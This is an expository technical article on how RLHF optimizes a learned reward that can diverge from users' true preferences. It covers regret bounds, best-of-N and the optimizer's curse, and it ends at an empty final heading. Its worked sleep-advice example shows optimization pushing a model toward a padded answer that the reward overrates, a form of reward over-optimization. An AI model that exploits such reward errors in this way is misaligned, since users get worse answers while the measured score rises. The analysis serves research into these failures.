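# Objective misspecification in the post-training of language models: the learned reward and the unobserved preference of the population

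## What does preference-based post-training optimize?

In preference-based post-training, developers adjust a language model toward answers that people prefer. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and an optimization procedure then changes the language model so that its answers score higher.

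Preference-based post-training can have a large effect. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, in which human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had gone through this stage to one with 175 billion that had not. But the procedure raises the score given by the learned reward. Whether users also get answers they value more depends on how closely that score follows their preferences, which nobody observes for the whole population.

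### From comparisons to a learned reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, uses the example prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Here x is the prompt and y is a complete response. In optimization, a language model is treated as a policy, π(y|x), a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy, π0, is the model before preference optimization begins. Given the sleep prompt, π0 will sometimes produce one sentence of advice (regular hours, no late caffeine, a dark room) and sometimes a structured plan with headings, a list for tonight and a list of daily habits.

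Labellers see two such responses side by side and choose one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give two reasons why developers collect choices rather than examples of ideal answers. Most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct instance to imitate. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this step, by Lambert's account, while Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs.

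To get from choices to a score, one needs an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference in their rewards:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A lead of 1.1 wins about three times in four. Fitting the reward then means choosing the function r under which the recorded choices are most probable, that is, the one that maximizes the log-likelihood

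Σ_i log σ(r(x_i, w_i) − r(x_i, l_i)),

where w_i is the response that won comparison i and l_i the one that lost. The result is the learned reward, r̂. If 75 labellers out of 100 prefer the structured plan to the single sentence, and nothing else constrains the two scores, the fit sets them log(75/25) ≈ 1.1 apart.

In practice, r̂ is a neural network, which also constrains the values it can assign. The network is typically a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features that the network computes for a prompt and response (4,096 of them in a model such as LLaMA 7B). Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. Because the network can compute features for any response, r̂ can score every possible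 response, including the overwhelming majority that no labeller compared.

Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, which may vary from prompt to prompt. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to the sleep prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the likelihood doesn't change either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent, and shows that they imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the objective below. Scores therefore have meaning only as differences between responses to one prompt, and a score of 3 for a sleep answer and 1 for a piece of code does not mean that the sleep answer is better.

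### From the learned reward to a policy

The obvious next step would be to find the policy with the highest expected r̂. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that this turns the language model into a degenerate distribution: with nothing to oppose it, all probability goes to whichever response scores highest. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from π0, and for each prompt maximize

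E[r̂(x,y)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π0),

where the expectation runs over responses y that π produces. The KL divergence, KL(π‖π0), is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts its probability on responses that were rare under π0. The number η is the optimization strength: the larger it is, the cheaper the drift. (Most papers write β for the price of drift, so that η = 1/β. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) has the strength multiplying the reward, as here.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the output.

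This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Multiply the objective by η, which does not change where its maximum lies, and put both terms under one expectation:

E[η·r̂(x,y) − log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x))].

Now define Z(x) as the sum of π0(y|x)·exp(η·r̂(x,y)) over all responses, and let

π_η(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(η·r̂(x,y)) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π_η into the expectation turns it into log Z(x) − KL(π‖π_η). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when π equals π_η, so π_η is the optimum:

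π_η(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(η·r̂(x,y)).

People call this the tilted policy. It reweights each reference probability by an exponential in the score. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat rewards that differ only by such a constant as equivalent. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayesian updating, with π0 as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence.

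Suppose π0 can give three answers to the sleep question: the single sentence, the structured plan, and a padded version of the plan that repeats the same tips under a dozen headings. π0 rarely produces the padded version, and no labeller has seen one, but it shares the features that led labellers to prefer the plan, so r̂ scores it highest.

| Response | Learned reward r̂ | Probability under π0 | Under π_η, η = 1 | Under π_η, η = 3 |
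|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Structured plan | 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Padded plan | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The plan produces its largest gain at moderate strength. At η = 3, an answer that the reference policy gave 5% of the time becomes the usual answer.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it sums over every text the model could write. Training algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) use samples instead. The model generates responses, r̂ scores them, and small updates make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The result approximates π_η, but it also depends on the limits of the network and on when the developers stop training.

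### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling also applies pressure, but without changing the model's parameters. It draws N responses from π0 and returns the one with the highest r̂. N controls the strength of the pressure, as η does above. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

The best of N draws scores no higher than a given response y exactly when all N draws score no higher than y. So if F(y) is the chance that one draw from π0 scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower, best-of-N returns y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this for finitely many responses with no tied scores. In the sleep example, best-of-N returns the padded plan whenever it is drawn at least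 once, which happens 19 percent of the time for N = 4 and 56 percent for N = 16.

Many papers take the KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from π0 to be log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For the three sleep answers and N = 16, the formula gives 1.84 and the true divergence is 1.45. The two values are close when N is not too large and every single response is improbable, as is often the case for long texts. The formula is therefore still a usable measure of how far the policy has moved, although it can overstate the distance.

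Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, while the tilted policy also depends on their size. If the padded plan had scored 1.2 rather than 2.0, best-of-N would return it just as often, but its share under the tilted policy at η = 3 would fall from 67 percent to about 15. By construction, the tilted policy is efficient at raising r̂, in that no other policy at the same KL divergence has a higher expected r̂. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) therefore uses exponential tilting as the frontier against which to compare best-of-N.

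### The learned reward and the population reward

Wang and colleagues define what users get out of the model as a separate quantity. Each user u has a latent reward r*_u(x,y), the value that this user places on response y to prompt x. The population reward r*(x,y) is the average of these rewards over the deployed model's users. For any reward function r, J_r(π) is the expected value of r when prompts come from their usual distribution and the policy π answers them. Training maximizes J_r̂(π), where r̂ is the learned reward, generally with some control on drift. Performance in use is J_r*(π). Both quantities involve the same policy and prompt distribution, so they can differ only because r̂ differs from r*.

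It may seem careless to collapse a population with different tastes into one average. For this criterion nothing is lost. A user's expected value from the policy is the sum over responses of π(y|x)·r*_u(x,y). Average that over users and, since π(y|x) is the same for everyone, the average passes through the sum and lands on the reward:

E_u[Σ_y π(y|x)·r*_u(x,y)] = Σ_y π(y|x)·r*(x,y).

Wang and colleagues prove the general version, for any distribution over reward functions. An answer that every user values at 0.5 therefore counts the same as one that half of them value at 1.5 and the other half at −0.5.

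That indifference depends on three assumptions. The first is that a single policy serves everyone without knowing who is asking. A system that could tell the two halves apart would do better by answering them differently. The second is that the criterion is the average. Someone who cared about the worst-served users would need the whole distribution of r*_u and would not rate the two answers equally. The third is that users' values share a common unit. Shifting one user's rewards by a constant for each prompt is harmless, but doubling them doubles that user's weight in r*, and it is not obvious how to determine the right scale. These assumptions do not undermine the definition, but they mean that r* depends partly on a choice about how to weight users, as well as on what those users prefer.

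In the sleep example, suppose 60 percent of users want a quick tip. They value the single sentence at 1, the structured plan at 0.5 and the padded plan at −1. The other 40 percent want something to follow, and value the three at −0.5, 2 and 1.5. The population reward is then 0.4 for the sentence, 1.1 for the plan and 0 for the padded plan, which r̂ had ranked first. Moving from π0 to the tilted policy with η = 1 raises the expected learned reward by 0.45 and the expected population reward by 0.07. Only changes are worth comparing here, because the level of r̂ is arbitrary. A developer who monitors only the learned reward would not see how little the population reward rose.

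Some rewards in current pipelines do not come from human comparisons. Lambert describes recipes that add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, and others that use a language model as the judge instead of human labellers. Checking whether an answer is correct removes the need to guess at opinion on that point, but a judge model's verdict is a proxy like r̂, an estimate that the optimizer treats as the objective.

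Wang and colleagues call this a "decision problem under objective misspecification". The developer must use r̂ to choose one policy in advance, but the policy's value depends on r*, which remains unobserved. They attribute the difference between r̂ and r* to having a finite number of comparisons that cover a limited set of responses. Only part of this difference necessarily shrinks as more comparisons are collected. They also stress that the misspecification is "decision-dependent", because optimization changes which responses the model produces and therefore where r̂ has to extrapolate. In a textbook problem with a wrong payoff table, the errors are the same whatever the decision-maker does. In the example here, the padded plan's score hardly mattered under π0, which gave that answer one time in twenty, but it largely determines the outcome at η = 3.

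## How does a wrong objective differ from estimation error?

A shop orders a perishable product each morning, before it knows how many customers will ask for it that day. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Suppose the shop sells each unit for 10, pays 2 for it and throws away whatever is left in the evening, and that demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. An order of q units sells q − q²/200 of them on average, so the expected profit is

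10(q − q²/200) − 2q = 8q − q²/20.

This peaks at an order of 80, with a profit of 320. Ordering q̂ instead loses (q̂ − 80)²/20.

Another way to find the 80 is to ask whether each further unit is worth stocking. A unit costs 2 and brings in 10 if it sells, so it pays for itself as long as its chance of selling is at least 0.2. Demand exceeds 80 with probability 0.2. For any distribution of demand, the same reasoning gives the 80th percentile.

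A real shop doesn't know the distribution of demand, but if it has a record of n past days, it can order the 80th percentile of that record. This order typically differs from the best order, 80, by about 40/√n, which makes the average loss about 80/n. Profit is nearly flat around its peak, so halving the error in the order cuts the loss to a quarter. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) finds the same 1/n rate for regret, the value lost relative to the best decision, in a general class of smooth problems. The result requires that the family of distributions the decision-maker fits contains the true one, and it assumes that the decision-maker knows the cost function.

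Suppose a clerk enters the unit cost as 5 instead of 2. By the shop's figures, an unsold unit and a missed sale each lose 5, so the best order appears to be the 50th percentile. As the record grows, the order approaches 50 and the loss approaches (50 − 80)²/20 = 45. The median of a finite record also varies from sample to sample, which adds about 125/n to the loss.

| Days of records | Average loss with the right cost | Average loss with the wrong cost |
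|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 46.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 45.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 45.01 |

More records make the mistaken order more stable. With 10,000 days of records, it varies by only about half a unit between samples, but it is still centered on 50. Checking only the stability of the recommendations would therefore not reveal the mistake.

### The regret of a language model

For a language model, let π* be the policy with the highest expected population reward, and π̂ the policy with the highest expected learned reward, both chosen from the same set of policies. The regret of π̂ is J_r*(π*) − J_r*(π̂), the value that users lose because the developer optimized r̂ instead of r*. To bound it, add and subtract the expected learned reward of each policy:

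J_r*(π*) − J_r*(π̂) = [J_r*(π*) − J_r̂(π*)] + [J_r̂(π*) − J_r̂(π̂)] + [J_r̂(π̂) − J_r*(π̂)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy in the set has a higher expected r̂ than π̂. Dropping it leaves

regret ≤ E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*],

where E_π averages over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. Regret can therefore arise because r̂ is too low on the responses that users would have valued most, or because it is too high on the responses that the developer ends up with.

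Adding a constant to r̂ for some prompt lowers one of these averages and raises the other by the same amount, so the bound depends only on differences between responses, as it should. The bound still holds if both the developer's objective and the regret include a penalty for drifting from π0. The penalty cancels within each bracket, and π* and π̂ become the tilted policies for r* and r̂.

In the sleep example, a model trained with no penalty for drift would always return the padded plan, which has a learned reward of 2.0 and a population reward of 0. The structured plan scores 1.1 on both and is the best answer for users. The regret is therefore 1.1, while the upper bound is (1.1 − 1.1) + (2.0 − 0) = 2.0. The bound exceeds the regret by 0.9 because the derivation dropped the middle bracket, which accounts for the padded plan's 0.9 lead over the structured plan in r̂.

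To see which part of the error more data would remove, one needs a fixed point between r̂ and r*. The limit reward, r∞, is the reward that the same fitting procedure would reach with unlimited comparisons of the same kind: the same sort of labellers, the same source of prompts and response pairs, the same form of reward model. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, use the corresponding object for distributions. Their θ^KL is the parameter value with the highest expected log-likelihood under the true distribution, whether or not any parameter value describes that distribution correctly. Splitting each error at r∞ gives

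regret ≤ (E_π*[r∞ − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r∞]) + (E_π*[r* − r∞] + E_π̂[r∞ − r*]).

The terms that compare r̂ with r∞ are estimation error. Like the shop's 125/n, they shrink as comparisons accumulate. They may shrink slowly, because the comparisons are most informative about responses that labellers see often, while the bound averages over the responses of π* and π̂. The terms that compare r∞ with r* correspond to the shop's 45. They vary a little because π̂ changes with r̂, but they converge to their value for the policy that is best under r∞, and that value is generally not zero.

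Whether more comparisons "of the same kind" would correct the padded plan's score depends on where the answers come from. If labellers compare pairs of answers drawn from π0, about one answer in twenty is a padded plan. With enough comparisons they will judge many of them, and the plan's score will move from 2.0 towards the value that fits their choices. At least part of the error was then estimation error. But if the pairs come from an older model that never writes padded plans, more comparisons will never include one, and the error will last. Buying more labels can therefore reduce the error for one developer but not for another, even if both start with the same r̂.

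A lasting error need not harm the decision either. Suppose that unlimited comparisons would lower the padded plan's score to 0.6 and leave the other two scores unchanged. The limit reward r∞ would still overrate the padded plan by 0.6, but the structured plan would rank first, and a developer who optimized r∞ would choose it. If the padded plan's score settled at 1.3 instead, it would still rank first, and users would keep losing 1.1 however many labels the developer collected. For a policy that can put all its probability on one response, only which response ranks first matters. If the objective also penalizes drift, the sizes of the errors matter as well.

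### A forecast that is too high

People can easily mistake one systematic effect of estimation error for the harm of a wrong objective. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest estimate averages about 0.85, rising to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

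*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves the general case in two steps, using the chosen option, A, and the truly best option, B. B is worth at least as much as A, so the estimate of A minus the true value of A is at least as large as the estimate of A minus the true value of B. A had the highest estimate, so that second difference is at least as large as the estimate of B minus the true value of B. Since the estimate of B is unbiased, this last quantity averages zero, so the overestimate of A must average zero or more.

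In the example with equal values, the forecast is 0.85 too high, but the choice is as good as any other because every option is worth zero. The same would happen in best-of-N sampling from equally good responses if the errors in r̂ were independent with unit variance. Increasing N from 3 to 10 would raise the average winning score from 0.85 to 1.54 but leave the population reward unchanged. Over-optimization differs because true quality falls while the learned reward is still rising. This happens only if the responses that r̂ overrates are also worse than the ones they displace, as the padded plan is.

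When the options differ in value, noise also causes some wrong choices. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same unit noise, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time and loses one or two units of value otherwise. The average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after tracing the mistake to their simulation.) More data reduces both the disappointment and the number of wrong choices. Nine times as many observations would cut the noise to a third, and the decision-maker would then pick the best option 98 percent of the time.

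The shop with the wrong unit cost, by contrast, earns more than it expects. It expects a profit of 5·50 − 50²/20 = 125 a day but makes 275, because its product costs less than the figure in its books. This is still 45 a day less than it could earn. Disappointment is therefore a poor test for a wrong objective, because it can occur when the payoff is right and can be absent when the payoff is wrong.

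Optimistic forecasts are also common outside work on learned rewards. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over ten years. All but two estimated the benefit of a new policy from a fitted model. Researchers usually defend such estimates by saying that their model is accurate and well calibrated, that the historical data came from random assignment, that the model family is well specified, or that they split the sample. Bastani shows that large spurious benefits can remain even when all four conditions hold. If a language model's learned reward predicts more benefit than people later report, that alone doesn't show that the developer had the wrong objective.

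Statisticians have ways to correct the forecast. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, approximate the optimistic bias analytically and subtract it. Their method generalizes the Akaike information criterion, which is used to compare statistical models. But Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that such corrections fix only the evaluation. A more accurate estimate of an ineffective policy's value doesn't yield a better policy.

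Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior estimate of the option's value. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, they shrink toward it by the same fraction, so the forecast improves but the ranking stays the same. If some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking can change. Suppose rewards for answers to the sleep question have a prior mean of zero and a variance of 1. The structured plan's score of 1.1 has an error variance of 0.25, while the padded plan's score of 2.0, which rests on no direct comparison, has an error variance of 4. The Bayesian estimates are then 1.1/1.25 = 0.88 for the structured plan and 2.0/5 = 0.40 for the padded one, so the structured plan ranks higher.

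The Bayesian remedy works because its calculation includes the size of the error. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. A developer can often estimate the variance of sampling noise from the data, but the difference between r∞ and r* isn't sampling noise. A developer who repeated the whole procedure on fresh comparisons would reproduce the difference each time without learning how large it is.

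### How post-training departs from the shop's problem

The shop has to estimate the distribution of demand, but it knows what each outcome is worth. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) examines the advantages of keeping the estimate separate from the values. In its introductory case, a decision-maker acts if the probability of some event exceeds c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP is the cost of acting when the event doesn't happen and c_FN is the cost of failing to act when it does. The shop's rule has this form, with a cost of 2 for stocking a unit that doesn't sell and 8 for missing a sale, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. The shop's estimate of demand was sound, so when someone notices the clerk's mistake, the shop corrects one number and computes a new order from the same records.

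A developer who trains on preferences has no recorded rewards to correct and must infer them from choices. If the assumption behind that inference is wrong, the error enters every score and then the model's parameters.

Gans treats RLHF as a case of building preferences into training. In his analysis, it improves welfare when the objective is stable and agrees with true quality, but it can amplify the misspecification when the learned reward doesn't match quality. He adds that one might still build preferences in because working out the right decision from a set of probabilities takes effort. That seems to apply here, since few users would want to choose among sampled answers using a table of probabilities.

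The shop also records its takings, how much it sold and what it paid its supplier. If its books wrongly put the cost at 5 a unit, an invoice for 2 a unit would soon reveal the error. These observations are noisy, and on a day when it sells out the shop may not learn how many more customers came, but each observation is a draw of the actual payoff. With enough such draws, a decision-maker can evaluate a policy that nobody has used yet, as Bastani and colleagues do by reweighting past outcomes. Suppose a trial gave each of two treatments to half the patients at random, and a new policy would give treatment A to a certain patient. That patient's outcome gets a weight of 2 if he received A and 0 if he received the other treatment. The reweighted average is an unbiased estimate of how the new policy would have done, provided that the evaluation uses outcomes that were not used to optimize the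 policy.

Deploying a language model produces no comparable record. The user may or may not sleep better after reading the sleep advice, but no log contains r*_u(x,y), the value of the answer to that user. A developer can observe ratings and follow-up questions, which are related to that value, but somebody has to specify the relation, and this raises the original problem of specifying the objective again. The developer can use held-out comparisons to check whether r̂ has overfitted its training set or the Bradley–Terry curve fits the choices badly. But if the labellers' preferences differ from the users', the held-out labels differ from the users' preferences in the same way as the training labels, so the comparisons don't reveal this error.

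The two problems also differ in how the estimate's use affects the error. The shop's order doesn't change how many people want the product, and all its records bear on the same fixed distribution. In post-training, the distribution depends on the decision, as Wang and colleagues stress, and the bound reflects this by averaging r̂ − r* over the responses of π̂. For the three sleep answers, r̂ − r* is −0.4 for the sentence, 0 for the structured plan and 2.0 for the padded plan. The average over π0 is −0.14, so a developer who checked r̂ on ordinary outputs would find it slightly too low. The average over the tilted policy is 0.25 at η = 1 and 1.33 at η = 3, although the scores and users' preferences haven't changed.

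### Is the contrast one of degree?

Other decision problems share these features. A hospital choosing between treatments has to decide how much pain relief is worth a given side effect, so it also has to estimate part of its payoff. Smith and Winkler note that in decision analysis, too, decision-makers typically never learn the true value of a recommended option, because they see at most one outcome.

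A shop's decisions can also affect its data. Suppose that a full shelf attracts customers, so that demand is uniform between 0 and 80 + q/4, where q is the order. A shop that keeps estimating demand from its recent records and ordering the 80th percentile will settle at an order of 80. Demand then ranges up to 100, the estimate is exactly right, and the expected profit is 320. An order of about 93 would earn 325 because larger orders raise demand, but the shop can't learn this from days when it ordered 80. Researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it changes what it predicts. Wang and colleagues describe a slightly different mechanism, in which users' preferences stay fixed and only the weights on r̂'s errors change. A performative effect in post-training would be a change in r* itself, for instance if people came to like the style of answer they kept receiving.

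The most direct challenge comes from standard problems in which the payoff is right but the model of the world is wrong. Suppose the shop with the correct cost of 2 assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution. Maximum likelihood sets the mean to the average recorded demand, which tends to 50. The 80th percentile of an exponential distribution with mean 50 is 80.5, so the shop orders almost exactly the right amount and loses only about 0.01 a day. But if the product costs 0.5 a unit, the best order is the 95th percentile of demand, which is 95. The fitted distribution puts that percentile at about 150, more than demand ever reaches. The shop then loses about 26 a day out of a possible 451, however much data it has.

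A loss can therefore persist as data accumulate even when the objective is right. Elmachtoub and colleagues study cases like this one, in which the cost function is known but the family of distributions doesn't contain the true one. They compare the method used above, estimate-then-optimize, with an integrated method that picks the parameter whose recommended decision would have cost least on the past data. For the cheap product, the integrated method would choose an exponential distribution with a mean of about 32. This distribution describes demand very poorly, but its 95th percentile is 95, which is the right order, so the lasting loss disappears.

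In their 2023 paper, estimate-then-optimize does better in large samples when the model is well specified, but the integrated method does better as soon as the model is even slightly wrong. The 2025 paper instead measures how misspecified the model is. One of its measures, δ, is the difference in true expected cost between the decisions that the two methods approach with unlimited data, and it is about 26 here. Estimate-then-optimize can still have the advantage when the model is nearly right. The paper bounds the regret of the integrated method by two terms that shrink like 1/√n plus the regret of the best decision that any member of the fitted family recommends, and this last term does not depend on n.

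Mathematically, the objection seems right. A reward model that can't represent the users' average preference and a demand model that can't represent the customers are both misspecified, and both leave some error however much data is collected, though the amount varies from case to case. The two cases differ in the evidence available for correcting that error. The integrated method can correct the shop's error because the shop can compute what any order would have earned on any past day. To choose a reward function the same way, by how much users would have gained from the policy it produces, a developer would need a record of what users gained. No such record exists, and collecting more comparisons doesn't replace it, because converting them into gains requires the assumption that was in doubt. This difference has exceptions. The hospital may never find out how patients fared ten years later,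 while a developer who trains a model only to solve equations can check every answer.

However similar a proxy is to the true objective, improving the proxy can make the outcome worse. Shen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?*, asks when a small change in a model's parameters that improves the training objective also improves the outcome of interest. To first order, this holds for every such change only if the gradients of the two objectives (the directions in which each rises fastest) point in exactly the same direction. Suppose the gradient of the learned reward is (1, 0) and the gradient of the population reward is (1, 1). A step of (1, 0) improves both, but a step of (1, −2) raises the learned reward and lowers the population reward by the same amount.

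When the training objective and the outcome only partly agree, some steps that improve the objective can harm the outcome, so the result depends on which steps training takes. In Shen's language-model experiments, deliberately corrupting the training signal moved the cosine between the gradients of the objective and the outcome from 0.074 to −0.605 (1 would mean full agreement, 0 a right angle). In all five runs, Shen then found directions that improved the training objective but worsened the outcome. The gradients were already nearly at right angles before the corruption, so even the uncorrupted signal gave little assurance that improving the objective would improve the outcome in general. These results concern small steps from a given model and don't determine where a long optimization will end up.

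### When only estimation error remains

Under some conditions, post-training with a learned reward is an ordinary estimation problem. Suppose that all users share the same reward r*, that the labellers are drawn from these users, and that they choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose also that the reward model is flexible enough to represent r*. If a share p of labellers prefers response y1 to y2, and the reward model predicts the share s, then the expected log-likelihood of one comparison is

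p·log s + (1 − p)·log(1 − s).

This is highest at s = p. With unlimited comparisons, the fit therefore reproduces the true share for every pair that labellers compare. Each share corresponds to exactly one difference in reward, so r∞(x,y1) − r∞(x,y2) equals r*(x,y1) − r*(x,y2).

Labellers need not compare every pair directly. If 75 percent of them prefer the structured plan to the single sentence and 71 percent prefer the padded plan to the structured one, the reward differences are 1.1 and 0.9. The limit reward then places the padded plan 2.0 above the sentence, even if nobody compared those two answers. It also predicts that 88 percent would choose the padded plan over the sentence, so a direct comparison with a result far from 88 percent would show that the Bradley–Terry assumption fails. However, a chain of compared pairs must connect all the responses that the policy might produce to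 a given prompt, which is the full-coverage condition. With 4,096 features and a vast number of possible texts, a reward model has to make most of these connections by generalizing from other responses, which works only if r* is a function of those features.

When all of these conditions hold, r∞ equals r* plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels in the bound. Only the difference between r̂ and r∞ remains. The developer is then like the shop with the right unit cost, and more comparisons bring the policy closer to the best one.

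The condition that all users share one reward is the hardest to defend. If users disagree, the share that prefers one response to another is an average of logistic functions of their individual reward differences. Because the logistic function isn't linear, the reward difference fitted to that share generally doesn't equal the difference between the two responses' rewards averaged over all users.

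## Can more comparisons reveal what the population prefers?

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. Seventy percent of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 30 percent value A at 0 and B at 3. The population reward is 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, so users would do better on average with B. Now let the labellers be a random sample of these users, each choosing by the Bradley–Terry model applied to his or her own values. The share that picks A is

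0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−3) = 0.7·0.731 + 0.3·0.047 ≈ 0.526.

A single reward function can match this share only if it scores A higher than B by log(0.526/0.474) ≈ 0.10. More comparisons would make the estimate of this difference more precise, but the developer would still train the model to give A, the worse answer.

The problem arises because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. A user in the minority already picks B 95 percent of the time, and valuing B more can raise that to 100 percent at most. Even if these users valued B at 1,000 instead of 3, A would still win 51.2 percent of the comparisons.

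### Borda scores

With three or more responses, one reward function generally can't match every share at once, so the fit has to compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show what the compromise is. Fix a prompt with m possible responses, and let P(y,z) be the share of labellers who choose y over z. Assume that every pair comes up equally often, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score it likes. The fit then maximizes the sum, over all pairs, of

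P(y,z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + P(z,y)·log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero. Since P(z,y) = 1 − P(y,z), this condition simplifies to

Σ_{z≠y} P(y,z) = Σ_{z≠y} σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side, divided by m − 1, is the Borda score of y, which is its average chance of being preferred to the other responses. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to the right side extends the sum to all m responses, including y itself. The right side is then the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. One response therefore has a higher limit reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

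The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the first-order condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

Borda scores can rank responses in the same order as their population rewards even when users disagree. If the users in the sleep example labelled the three answers themselves, the Borda scores would be 0.67 for the structured plan, 0.49 for the single sentence and 0.34 for the padded plan, and the population rewards follow the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree whenever users' departures from the average value are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, with a mild condition on that distribution. In the 70/30 example, the departures are 0.3 and −0.7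 for A but −0.9 and 2.1 for B, so the distributions differ and the result doesn't apply.

Their simulation shows how much the ranking by Borda score can differ from the ranking by average value. The options are numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values option a at a. From 0.8 upward, half the population values it at 2a and the other half at zero, so the average value is still a. The reward they fitted to simulated comparisons closely followed the Borda score. Under that score, the best option, with an average value of 1, ranks level with an option worth 0.45. The best option beats every other option among the half who like it and almost none among the rest, and the Borda score ignores how strongly people prefer it.

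### The choice of pairs

Developers don't usually draw pairs uniformly. If they draw each response in a pair independently from some distribution D, the same derivation applies, but the Borda score becomes the average chance of beating a response drawn from D. The limit reward then depends on which alternatives the labellers saw, even though these don't affect how much users value a given response.

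*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average value. It beats the first response in 50.2 percent of direct comparisons, but the first does better against the third (57 percent against 52). The order of the top two therefore depends on how often the third response appears. If the first two are drawn equally often, the second response leads until the third makes up about 3.7 percent of the responses drawn, and the first leads above that.

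To see how common such reversals are, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different political groups valued each option in 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the sampling distribution could change the Borda order in 306 of the questions and the top choice in 136. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23 percent of the probability between options, starting from uniform sampling, was enough. Survey options are very different from chatbot responses, and the values are estimates from a choice model, but the questions were not designed to produce reversals.

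Language models create the same problem by paraphrasing. If a model expresses one substantive answer in thirty ways and another in two, the first answer counts for more in every response's Borda score. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting is not robust to such near-copies, and they offer a correction that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones. The correction needs a measure of similarity between responses, so someone has to decide when two answers count as the same.

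### What single comparisons leave out

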